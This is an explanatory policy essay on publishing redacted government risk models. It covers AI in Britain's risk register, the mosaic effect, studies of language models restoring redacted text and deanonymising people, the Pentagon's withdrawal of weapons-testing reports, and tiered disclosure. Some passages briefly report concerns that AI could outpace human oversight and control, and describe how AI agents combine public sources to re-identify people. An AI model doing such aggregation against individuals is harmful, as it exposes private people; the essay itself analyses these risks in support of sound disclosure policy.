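A water company can learn from the published attack scenarios that it should prepare to lose control of its systems and spend months recovering. It can run an exercise for this without knowing who the attackers are or how they got in. The scenarios are much less useful for deciding which defence to buy, because they don't divide the attack into steps with separate chances of success.

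### Where AI appears

AI appears in several parts of the government's published risk material, but neither the guide nor the July announcement lists an AI failure or a loss of control over an AI system as a separate emergency.

| Where AI appears | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | AI can automate attacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled people | How much this changed any score |
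| Dependence on technology | Advances in technology and AI have increased reliance on vulnerable systems | Whether any scenario begins with an AI failure |
| Chronic risks, meaning long-term challenges | AI can make sudden emergencies worse | Which emergencies, and by how much |
| A separate government AI risk register | It includes loss-of-control scenarios | What happens in them, how likely they are and how much harm they do |

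The likelihood bands are so wide that AI could have a large effect without changing a score. If it raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 24%, the published likelihood would still be 5–25%. An unchanged score between two editions is therefore not evidence that AI made no difference.

The guide uses cyber attacks as its example of how AI affects other risks. It does not mention AI as a factor in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which are among the main concerns of Jackson and colleagues. Officials may have judged the effect small, or decided that describing it would be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the new scenario for interference in democracy does not name AI either, but it includes "deterioration of the online information space", which could involve AI.

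The government assesses chronic risks using a different method, set out in a separate publication, the Chronic Risks Analysis. The departments responsible for each sudden emergency must then provide evidence of how AI, climate change and other chronic risks interact with it. This evidence probably includes much of what an outside modeller would want, such as a judgement of how far AI increases the number of attackers, but the guide describes only the requirement to provide it.

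Loss of control is the clearest gap. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI risk register already covers them. The government does not appear to have published that register, so outsiders probably cannot compare its scenarios with those of academic researchers.

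In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. A worst-case scenario like the one for floods could show a hospital manager how fast such an incident might unfold and which services would fail first, without explaining how anyone would cause it.

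### Judgements without scenarios

Other British bodies publish conclusions about AI risk instead of scored scenarios. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic research and open sources. The assessment gives their judgements and their confidence in them, but not the sources behind each one. This protects informants and interception methods, usually the most sensitive part of an intelligence report.

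The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, which on the British intelligence scale means a chance of roughly 80–90%. It also judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want. This gives risk modellers a reason to raise the number of attempts or the chance of success and leave attackers' motives unchanged, but the assessment doesn't give the size of the increase.

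The NCSC also warned in November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and judged China likely to be the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). That sounds much more alarming than the register's 5–25% likelihood for cyber attacks over the same length of time. The two can be consistent, because the register's figure is for a reasonable worst case, while a much smaller attack would fulfil the NCSC's warning. But readers can't tell from either one how likely an attack of intermediate severity is.

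The NCSC's view may also have changed since July. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title suggests that a five-month-old register could be out of date. Revising a short assessment is much easier than rescoring 95 risks.

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the science department, gave even less detail when it wrote to the Prime Minister on November 29, 2026. The four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, came from the institute's two directors, and the government released it the next day. Its central judgement is that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", possibly with significant harm. The directors say they "remain highly uncertain" and find no reliable evidence that current safety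 techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The passages of the letter that Burnham and the press quoted give no probability, date or path from a loss of control to a particular harm. If the directors are as uncertain as they write, they may have had no number to redact. But the AI Security Institute also states on its website that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the letter's vagueness is due to secrecy.

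A bare judgement is also easy to misreport. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes the letter as saying that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, shows that Burnham said this himself after he had finished quoting the letter. The passage he read out calls the prospect "highly uncertain".

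The one statistic Burnham gave Parliament was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the counts, this is almost useless as a parameter, because it would be true whether reports had gone from six in half a year to seven in a month or from 600 to 700. Some of the rise could come from victims becoming better at recognising AI, or more willing to report it.

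The letter was still useful for setting an agenda. Burnham used it to argue for international action and proposed four principles, including independent verification and a requirement that developers tell governments and the public about risks. Setting an agenda takes less information than choosing between two defences, but people have to trust the institute because the quoted passages give them very little to check.

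### The United States

The United States has no regular public document that scores risks the way Britain does. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment and published a summary that December. The summary listed 23 kinds of event and set a threshold for each. A cyber attack on data, for example, had to cause at least $1 billion of economic loss to count. The estimates of each event's likelihood and harm stayed in the classified version.

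American readers learned fairly exactly what counted as a national emergency, but not whether to worry more about a cyber attack or a dam failure. British readers can make that comparison, at least roughly, but often have to guess how large the event is. The British version is clearly better for setting priorities. A precise definition is useful to someone building their own risk model because it shows which past incidents to count.

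Neither AI failures nor AI misuse had its own entry in 2011. Congress widened the scope with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could devastate civilisation, including those from emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, and its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

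RAND's researchers treat AI both as something that could make the other catastrophes worse and as a threat in its own right to infrastructure, government and human control. They worked mainly from published research, so they could release their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Readers can trace their sources, which they can't do with the British register. But a study of public literature can reveal little about what particular attackers are planning, which is where a government's secret information would help most.

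US intelligence agencies also publish an annual threat assessment. AI was a major theme of the March 2026 edition, which discussed the technology's use in combat and its economic importance but left out disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Four months later the British government added interference in democracy to its register. Readers cannot tell whether the American omission reflects classification, a lower estimate of the risk or a political preference.

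### Who uses the public versions

The best evidence of use comes from local emergency planning. England has 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, and each produces a risk register for its area. The Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*, for a borough in west London, assesses the local likelihood and impact of worst-case scenarios developed nationally. A working group meets every two years to make these assessments, which guide the borough's plans, training and exercises. The county register that Staffordshire Prepared (2026) issued in April lists risks such as the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications.

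Hillingdon's method is a simple form of policy testing with a redacted model. The forum keeps the national scenario but replaces the national scores with its own. It can do this because it knows the local roads, hospitals and rivers. This would be harder for AI, because a borough has no local knowledge of how capable AI systems will be in two years and would need the national estimate.

The guide gives examples of priorities from all 38 forums, and none of the examples mentions AI. Two forums' examples mention cyber security (Gloucestershire, and Nottingham and Nottinghamshire). The list is only illustrative, but the absence of AI is consistent with forums having no separate AI scenario to adapt. The local registers are also imperfect evidence for the value of the public version, because some planners have clearance to see more than it contains.

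There is less evidence from businesses. In August the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) presented the new edition to its members, who plan how organisations keep running in a crisis. That shows professional interest, but not that any firm changed its plans or spending. Public evidence that insurers use the register is even harder to find. Insurers need to know how often losses of every size occur, but the register gives them one bad case with a likelihood that may be wrong by a factor of five.

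## What can be inferred from a redacted release

Britain's risk register often gives readers too little information, but a public version can also reveal more than its owners intended. One reason is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately can become revealing when combined. David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), describes it as a basic principle of intelligence gathering. An item of little or no use to its holder can become valuable once other items make its significance clear.

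Readers can infer the redacted parts of a risk model by doing arithmetic on the published numbers, combining the release with other sources, or guessing from the surrounding text. An agency can use a spreadsheet to check what the arithmetic would reveal. It is harder to check what other sources would reveal, because the agency has to know what else is public, and harder still to check what readers could guess, because that depends on their skill.

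### Arithmetic on published totals

Withholding one chance in the invented example is useless if readers have all the other numbers, and withholding all three may not be enough either. The published loss, attempts and harm per success still fix the overall chance of success:

$100 million ÷ (20 × $500 million) = 0.01

A published overall chance of 0.01 reveals little about any one of the three steps, since many sets of three chances multiply to 0.01. But if open sources give the first chance as 0.5 and the second as 0.2, a reader can calculate the third as 0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.1. The reader then has a number the agency did not publish, for the step that relies on an unrepaired flaw.

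Open sources rarely give such exact figures. If they give a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the first probability and 0.15 to 0.25 for the second, the third is between about 0.07 and 0.17. That range is still narrower than the 0.05 to 0.2 that the agency might have chosen to publish.

Publishing ranges for the probability of each step doesn't help much if the agency also publishes the exact total. With ranges of 0.3–0.7, 0.1–0.3 and 0.05–0.2 and a loss of $100 million, every value in each range remains possible, so the release looks safe when officials check it by itself. But a reader who learns the first two probabilities elsewhere can use the total to calculate that the third is 0.1.

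Readers can also combine yes-or-no findings to narrow down a redacted figure. If they know only that the loss is between $15 million and $420 million, learning whether it exceeds the midpoint halves that range. Seven such findings, each halving the remaining range, would leave a range about $3 million wide.

### What a ranking of defences gives away

A government may want to publish which defences work best without publishing any numbers from the model. Suppose it compares three defences, each of which lowers the chance of passing one step by five percentage points.

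| Step | Chance without the defence | Chance with it | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |

The share of an attacker's chance of success that a defence removes at a step is the size of the cut divided by the original chance, so a cut of a given size is most effective at the step attackers find hardest. The ranking of defences alone would therefore show an attacker that the third step is the one to work on. If the agency also published the percentages, readers could recover the hidden original chance by dividing the cut by the share removed: 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1.

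A ranking can help attackers even more directly when they have a choice of routes. If one route has a 30% chance of working and another has a 20% chance, the agency will recommend closing the first, and attackers will learn that it is easier. But defenders need the same advice, and it stops being useful to attackers once the route is closed.

A ranking is a reliable clue about the steps only if readers know how strong each defence is. Policy A acts on the easiest step but beats Policy B because it makes a larger proportional cut. An attacker who assumed the best policy guards the hardest step would pick the wrong step. The agency could also compare defences that each halve the chance of success at one step. Each would remove half of the loss, so readers would learn nothing about the steps, but the agency couldn't use the comparison to choose between the defences either.

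### Checking a release against other sources

Readers may be able to work out a redacted figure by combining different documents, even if officials cleared each one correctly. Suppose the agency announces that Policy B would remove a fifth of the loss, a proportion that is safe to publish on its own. Another department later consults on the rules for Policy B and sets a target that no more than 8 attempts in 100 should get past the third step. A reader with both documents can calculate the original chance of getting past that step as 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1.

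Readers can also infer redacted information by comparing editions of the same document. If one year's public version gives a combined loss of $20 million for two scenarios, and the next year's gives $10 million after the agency drops one of them, subtraction reveals the loss from the dropped scenario. Experts can also combine documents without using any numbers, as Valsorda did with the cryptography warnings of December 2026.

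HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes how someone could file many requests over time and use AI to combine the answers, because US agencies don't ask requesters why they want a record. The researcher, Simmons, warns that this could reveal patterns in how law enforcement agencies operate.

An agency may even leak a risk model while building it. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests AI research agents that answer questions using both a company's private documents and the public web. Someone who sees only the agent's web searches can combine them to infer private facts, even if each search looks harmless. An analyst who gave such an agent the full version of a risk model would risk leaking its contents in the same way.

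An agency should check a release as a whole, together with any other information its readers could have. It should list the items it wants to hide and try to derive each one from the new text, earlier public versions, answers to information requests, ministers' statements and other departments' publications. If a hidden item can be derived too precisely, the agency should also remove one of the details in the new text that help reveal it, choosing the one readers will miss least.

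In the invented example, the additional item to withhold is probably the number of attempts, 20 a year. A reader who knew the loss, the harm and the first two chances could then work out only that the number of attempts multiplied by the third chance equals 2. That fits 20 attempts and a chance of 0.1, but also 10 attempts and 0.2, or 40 and 0.05. A finance ministry would still have the $100 million figure it needs for an investment decision. Withholding the number of attempts doesn't work if public reports give it, so the agency has to check for such reports first.

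Even this rule can't guarantee safety. Ten published items form 1,013 combinations of two or more, before anyone counts outside sources.

### How well language models recover hidden information

Klein (2024) argued in *AI and Declassification*, a Lawfare analysis, that language models may be well suited to guessing redacted text, because they are trained to predict text from its context. Experienced analysts can also guess missing words, but governments have few of them, and a model can go through far more documents. A black box over the original text makes guessing easier, because the surrounding words remain and the size of the box indicates the length of the hidden text.

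Klein, a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, offered no measurements. Later experiments suggest that an AI system's success at restoring redacted text depends heavily on whether the hidden information also exists somewhere the system can find it. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, masked names, dates, places and similar details in several kinds of document and measured how many of the masked passages an AI system could restore exactly.

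| Background documents available to the system | Wikipedia biographies | European human rights rulings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| General background | 8% | 11% |
| The same, plus originals of other documents | 10% | 14% |
| The same, plus the original of the masked document | 80% | 66% |

The last row mostly measures the system's ability to find a copy rather than to guess. Details that identify a person directly, such as names, were harder to restore in the court rulings. The system recovered under 1% of them without the original and 29% with it. The main model was small even for 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But the biographies and rulings were already public, and the model may have seen some in training, which would inflate its scores.

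These results suggest that redacting a risk model protects an intelligence report that exists nowhere else much better than a step copied from a public catalogue. If a redacted probability is just an expert estimate, an attacker could approximate it by asking a language model. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, the model's probabilities were close to the experts', but it was much less reliable on the number of attackers, so redacting that number would protect more than redacting the probabilities.

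AI systems that can search the web are much better at combining sources. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues report that such a system identified pseudonymous people from their online profiles and conversations with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li tested such systems on 822 artificial interviews built from public facts about real people. The five best configurations correctly named 47–48% of the people. Once a person appeared in the search results, the systems correctly identified them about nine times in ten, so the main difficulty was finding the person.

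Wen and Li also tested ways of editing the text, on 143 interviews that at least one system had already identified. Software that masked named people, places and organisations lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and 85% of the interviews were still identified by at least one system. An ordinary description of someone's job, project and dates was often enough to identify them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut accuracy to 34%, although some systems detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

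The people in these interviews had all described themselves online, which makes them easier to find than most. An unrepaired flaw known only to an inspector won't have been posted there. The experiment is most relevant to redactions that replace a name with a category. A scenario that refers to "an electricity supplier" but keeps the region, the date and the length of the power cut may be easy to trace to one company. A wrong guess can also do harm, because a company could be blamed for a weakness it doesn't have. In the experiment, when the right person appeared in the search results but a system did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

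*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites an earlier study that found little risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court rulings, though it warned that this could change. The risk may have risen quickly. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web, while the best configuration of GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%.

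AI can also help with redaction. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) test this in *RedacBench* on 514 texts, some from governments. They score each edited text by which facts a reader could still infer from it, not just by which words were removed. More advanced models removed sensitive facts more thoroughly but still struggled to keep the harmless ones.

Klein recommends that agencies try to recover their own redacted text with language models before release. He also suggests replacing black boxes with short bracketed descriptions, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, because the descriptions don't show the length of the hidden text. He calls a drastic cut in transparency "deeply misguided" because it would damage public trust.

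### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

In July 2026 the US Department of Defense restricted a large set of public documents, citing AI-assisted aggregation. The documents came from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 to independently oversee weapons testing. Its annual reports describe how major weapons perform and where they fall short.

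On July 30 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports, all unclassified. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, attributes the order to the office's director, Amy Henninger. The department argued that adversaries could use AI and other tools to turn scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The department moved the reports to a secure network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel and certain government staff and contractors. Getting one involves an FBI background check.

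Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in an August 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They accepted that some findings have to be classified, but pointed out that when a DOT&E report is classified or controlled, the law requires the director to also give Congress a version that can be distributed without restriction. They asked, "What analysis drove this decision?" and requested an answer by August 26.

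The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cites another law that requires the department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. It doubts that a wish for better security can override either law.

Other critics suspected that the department wanted less scrutiny. In May 2025 Hegseth had ordered the office's staff cut by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, and the department later proposed spending $1.5 trillion in 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, called that sequence "suspicious" in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

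The restriction was also incomplete. On August 17 POGO found the reports still on the department's public website, where anyone with the right address could open them, and it gathered the links and archived the documents. A foreign intelligence service has had up to 25 years to save its own copies, so hiding the old reports mainly inconveniences journalists, congressional staff and members of the public who haven't seen them before. Restricting future reports would deny adversaries new information, but it would harm oversight much more than hiding the old ones does. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether the department plans to restrict future reports.

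The department's worry is still plausible. Officials cleared these reports one at a time over 25 years, and for much of that period combining them would have taken a team of analysts. A long series of test results for the same weapons might well reveal persistent weaknesses that no single report makes obvious. But the department's public explanation includes no example, even in general terms, of something an adversary could learn only by combining the reports.

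### The case against the mosaic argument

American agencies were using this argument long before they mentioned AI. Just Security notes that they have increasingly invoked it since September 2001 to resist freedom-of-information requests. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that are impossible to disprove, conflict with the Freedom of Information Act and invite abuse. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

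In a mosaic claim, an agency asserts that an item harmless on its own would complete a picture. The claim is hard to disprove because the agency can't describe the picture without revealing it, and a requester who doesn't know the other pieces can't show that this one doesn't fit. Later events don't settle the question either. When nothing bad happens, the agency can credit secrecy if it withheld the item, or reply that the adversary is still missing a piece if a court ordered its release.

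The argument also has no natural limit, because almost any fact could matter in combination with another. The same reasoning could justify withholding one page of a risk model or the entire model. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, complained to Defense Media Network in 2011 that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything an agency considers dangerous.

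Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the undisputed point that insignificant pieces of information can become significant together, but objects when an agency cites this general truth to justify keeping a particular record secret. The same argument would apply equally well to a record that reveals nothing more when combined with other information.

These critics wrote when combining thousands of documents was slow and expensive. AI strengthens the agencies' case by making their factual claim true more often. It also makes the claim much easier to test, because an agency can now try to assemble the mosaic itself.

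### Telling a sound use from a pretext

The best evidence that a redaction is justified would come from an experiment that could have shown otherwise. In the invented example, the agency could give two teams the same AI tools and public sources, but give only one team the $100 million total. If the team without the total can only place the third chance between 0.05 and 0.2, while the other team arrives at 0.1, the total makes the estimate more precise and the agency has grounds to withhold it. If both teams do equally well, withholding the total does not provide any protection.

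The Pentagon could do the same with its testing reports. One team would compile a list of weaknesses from the reports and other public sources, such as government audits, and a second team would use only the other sources. Officials with access to classified data would then judge which weaknesses were real. They could give the results to a judge or a congressional committee without publishing the list. An experiment like this can show whether a release is dangerous now, but it can't prove that the release will stay safe, because next year's AI systems may find weaknesses that this year's missed.

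Without an experiment, a judge can still ask for a specific account of the harm. In September 2025 a federal court in Washington criticised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for "little more than boilerplate language" about intelligence methods, according to the Justice Department's summary of *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). In April 2026 the same court let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to restrict exports to certain foreign companies. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the department had identified specific harms, such as exposing what American intelligence can collect and whom it targets. The 2025 case did not concern the mosaic theory, but a judge could similarly ask an agency to specify what a combination of information would reveal and which piece is missing.

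An official who classifies a compilation of unclassified facts must be able to describe the damage its release would do. The Pentagon does not appear to have classified the testing reports, so it has not had to meet that standard. If the reports are unclassified, labeling them "controlled unclassified information" would not let the department refuse a freedom-of-information request for them. In June the department proposed a law to change that. The privacy group EPIC joined a coalition that urged Congress to reject the proposal (EPIC, 2026).

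The scope of a restriction is also evidence of the reason for it. An agency worried about a particular combination of details can remove the one that completes it and leave the rest. The Pentagon instead hid every annual report back to 2000, including many that probably describe weapons it has since changed or retired. It also left the files on a public website, which fits poorly with an urgent threat, though that may have been a mistake.

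The department's record gives further grounds for suspicion. It kept these reports off its website for years after 2001, though printed copies were still available, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon weapons test report harder to get since 9/11*. Under the Biden administration, the office put many performance details into a restricted version, as Breaking Defense reported, but later stopped after public criticism. In July 2026, the month the testing reports disappeared, the Pentagon blocked the Government Accountability Office's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter. That had not happened in two decades of such reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

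This history shows that fear of AI is at most part of the explanation. It doesn't prove a pretext, since a department could have had the same security worry for 25 years. An example of past harm would help the department's case, but such examples are scarce. When the Pentagon raised the classification of its nuclear inspection results some years ago, it never claimed that earlier reporting on them had harmed nuclear security, according to CBS News. The absence of known harm is weaker evidence about AI, because the tools are new and an adversary that had built a useful profile would keep it secret.

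## Who may see the full version

After the Pentagon took its weapons-testing reports off the public web, people with a military identity card could still read them. A government can restrict the full version of a risk model in a similar way, so that some outsiders can check and use what the public can't see. How well this works depends on which credential the government requires, because a clearance, an identity card and a signed contract prove different things about the holder.

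### What each credential proves

| Credential | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Officials looked into the person's background and decided to trust them with secrets up to a certain level | Any knowledge of AI, or any reason to see a particular document |
| Need to know | The person's work requires this particular information | That the person can keep it secret |
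| Official identity card | Who the person is and which official body they work for | That their work has anything to do with the document |
| Professional or institutional approval | A university, professional body or agency considers the person competent or their project legitimate | That the person would resist pressure to reveal a secret |
| Confidentiality contract | The person has promised secrecy and risks a lawsuit for breaking the promise | Competence or honesty |

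The US executive order on classification requires people to have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before they see classified information. A need to know means needing the specific information to perform or assist in a government function. This makes independent checking difficult, because an economist who wants to look for errors in a risk model is not assisting the government unless an agency has asked for the review. The agency that built the model can therefore often choose its own critics. The order lets agencies waive the need to know for historians, so an exception for other researchers would have a precedent.

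A confidentiality contract is quicker to arrange than a security clearance and can specify exactly what the person may not reveal. But the only way to enforce it is to sue after the secret is out. An insurance company with a reputation to protect will take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, but someone who intends to sell the secret to a foreign government probably won't.

None of these credentials proves both competence and discretion, so an agency will usually have to combine them. For an outside researcher, it could rely on a university to vouch for the researcher's expertise and on a background check to assess the researcher's discretion.

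### Tiered disclosure

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe supported reserving the most detailed material for trusted technical bodies and sharing general insights from risk models widely. Some participants thought that the level of detail each recipient gets should depend on its security clearance or its legal duties and powers.

A hospital regulator may have a legal duty to prepare hospitals for cyber attacks but no staff with security clearance, while a defence contractor may have hundreds of cleared staff but no responsibility for hospitals. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether clearance or legal responsibility should count for more, or who would decide that a technical body can be trusted. They list the design of tiered disclosure among their research priorities, so the proposal is still an outline.

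Participants also suggested giving different scenarios to different audiences. A bank regulator could receive the full scenario for an attack on payments but only a summary of the scenario for an attack on power stations. Dividing a model by subject as well as by level of detail limits what any one leak can reveal.

People must also be willing to disclose scenarios. Suppose an AI company, an outside evaluator or a government body discovers a way to do serious harm and warns others before anyone has a defence. If an attack follows, victims might sue the discoverer, and its reputation might suffer, even if the warning was sensible. Workshop participants feared that discoverers would therefore keep quiet, and suggested a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who disclose in good faith.

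An unconditional safe harbour could also protect someone who posts a complete attack plan online. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for safety researchers and auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices, and without leaving a gap in liability. Such a condition could require the discoverer to warn the people who can build a defence before telling anyone else.

Some participants wanted a body independent of both government and industry to handle the sharing of such information. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. NASA is a government agency, but it doesn't regulate airlines, and nervous companies may care more about that separation than about full independence from the state.

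### Tiers for the invented example

The table shows one way to apply the workshop's idea to the invented example.

| Audience | Credential | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | None | An attack has three steps, described in general terms. The expected annual loss is $60–200 million. Policy A prevents more harm than Policy B, and both are worth buying. |
| Local planners | Official role | The public version, plus which local services a successful attack would interrupt, how quickly and for how long |
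| Insurers and investors | Contract for insurers, none for investors | Insurers also learn that attacks succeed 0.2 times a year on average and do $500 million of harm each time. Investors get only the public version, when everyone else does. |
| Outside researchers | Institutional approval, background check and contract | A working copy of the model, with the names and chances of the three steps and the experts' reasons, but only a range for the number of attempts and no details of the unrepaired flaw |
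| Cleared officials | Clearance and need to know | Whatever their work requires, up to the full version, including the flaw and the intelligence report behind the 20 attempts |

Few officials need the full version. The finance ministry needs the $100 million loss figure and the costs of the policies, while whoever arranges the repair needs the details of the flaw but not the loss figure. Even officials with a security clearance may not be allowed to see the AI company's test results, because the company supplied them in confidence and may have limited who can see them.

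The agency has to check for the mosaic effect between tiers as well as within them. A researcher who knows the three chances can calculate that 1% of attempts succeed, and an insurer knows that there are 0.2 successes a year. If they shared these figures, they could divide 0.2 by 0.01 to get the number that the agency withheld from both of them, 20 attempts a year.

Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely. If each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 readers and about 63% with 1,000. This is a reason to keep the tier that sees the most detail small, even if everyone in it seems trustworthy.

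Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI company being audited could show its most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. In the invented example, two of the researchers could inspect the flaw at the agency's offices and tell the others only whether a chance of 0.1 looks reasonable. An AI summary would be harder to rely on, since the researchers couldn't compare it with the original.

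### The chemical-plant scenarios

The United States has used a tiered system of access for another set of dangerous scenarios since 2000. Plants that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals must work out how a hypothetical accident, including the worst case, would affect the surrounding area, and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a risk management plan. The results show how far a toxic cloud or a blast would travel, which helps neighbours prepare but could also help an attacker choose a target.

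The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) gave the government a year to assess how much putting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. In the meantime, the public could see the scenarios only without the plants' names and locations, although most plants had to hold a public meeting about their plans or, if they were small businesses, post a summary.

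The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "both real and credible". The department was mainly concerned about the collection as a whole, which would provide "one-stop shopping" for anyone choosing a target among 15,000 plants. It was also concerned about anonymity, because people are less likely to seek information for a crime if they have to identify themselves, and it thought the internet did not allow monitoring of who reads what.

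Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research*, quote the EPA's companion assessment, which found, by contrast, that disclosure would probably bring "a significant reduction in the number and severity" of accidental releases. They write for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that campaigns for public access to environmental information.

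Both assessments could be right. The rules that followed in August 2000, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), were meant to keep the benefit of disclosure while making it hard to assemble the whole collection.

| Who | What they must show | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Nothing | Some of the assumptions behind each scenario, such as wind speed and the safety equipment considered |
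| Anyone who submits an address | Nothing | Whether the address might be within reach of an accident at one or more plants |
| Visitors to a federal reading room | Government photo ID and a signature | Paper scenarios for up to 10 plants a month, anywhere in the country |
| People who live or work nearby | Proof of where they live or work, and a signature | Paper scenarios for every plant that could affect the local area |
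| Qualified researchers | EPA approval | Scenarios with the plants' names, which they may not pass on |
| Officials | An official use | Electronic copies |

Nobody in this system needs a security clearance, but officials must have an official use for the information, a requirement much like a need to know. Even a volunteer firefighter counts as an official. Officials and researchers who willfully break the rules face fines but not prison. Each plant they disclose counts as a separate offence, and total fines are capped at $1 million a year. A company may publish its own scenario, and officials may then discuss it freely.

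The rules restrict access to the full collection of plans more than access to individual facts. An official may tell residents how far a cloud from the local plant would travel, as long as that part of the plan isn't reproduced. The official may not publish a national ranking of plants by danger. The reading-room limit has a similar effect. There were 11,510 plants in 2023, so a visitor who read 10 plans a month would need about 96 years to read them all. A hundred visitors could read them all in a year by dividing them up, but each would have to show identification and sign in.

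The information the EPA may put online is mostly a scenario's assumptions and leaves out the main result. An engineer can see whether a company assumed a realistic wind speed, but not how far a toxic cloud would travel. This helps outsiders spot careless modelling without telling an attacker which plant could do the most damage. Similarly, an agency could publish an AI risk model's formula and general assumptions while keeping the estimated losses of named companies secret.

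### Changes to public access since 2017

The recent disputes concern other parts of the plans, such as accident histories and chemical names, which the 1999 act did not restrict. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) acknowledges that the agency had still restricted access to the whole database. EPA staff apparently withheld more than the dangerous part, as the nuclear regulator's staff did with reactor risk models.

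A 2017 rule would have required plants to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days. The EPA rescinded that requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's assessment from 2000. In 2024 it brought back a narrower version for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are no longer than that.

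The EPA also put most of the unrestricted information online in March 2024, in a searchable tool with a map. In January 2025, industry groups asked the government to remove the tool, which they considered a security risk. The EPA took it down that April, according to The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025).

Ten days later, in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025), the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters argued that restoring the tool would save lives. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, the coalition has since added the plants to its own online map, which shows how close they are to schools and hospitals. Removing the tool therefore did little to hide where the plants are.

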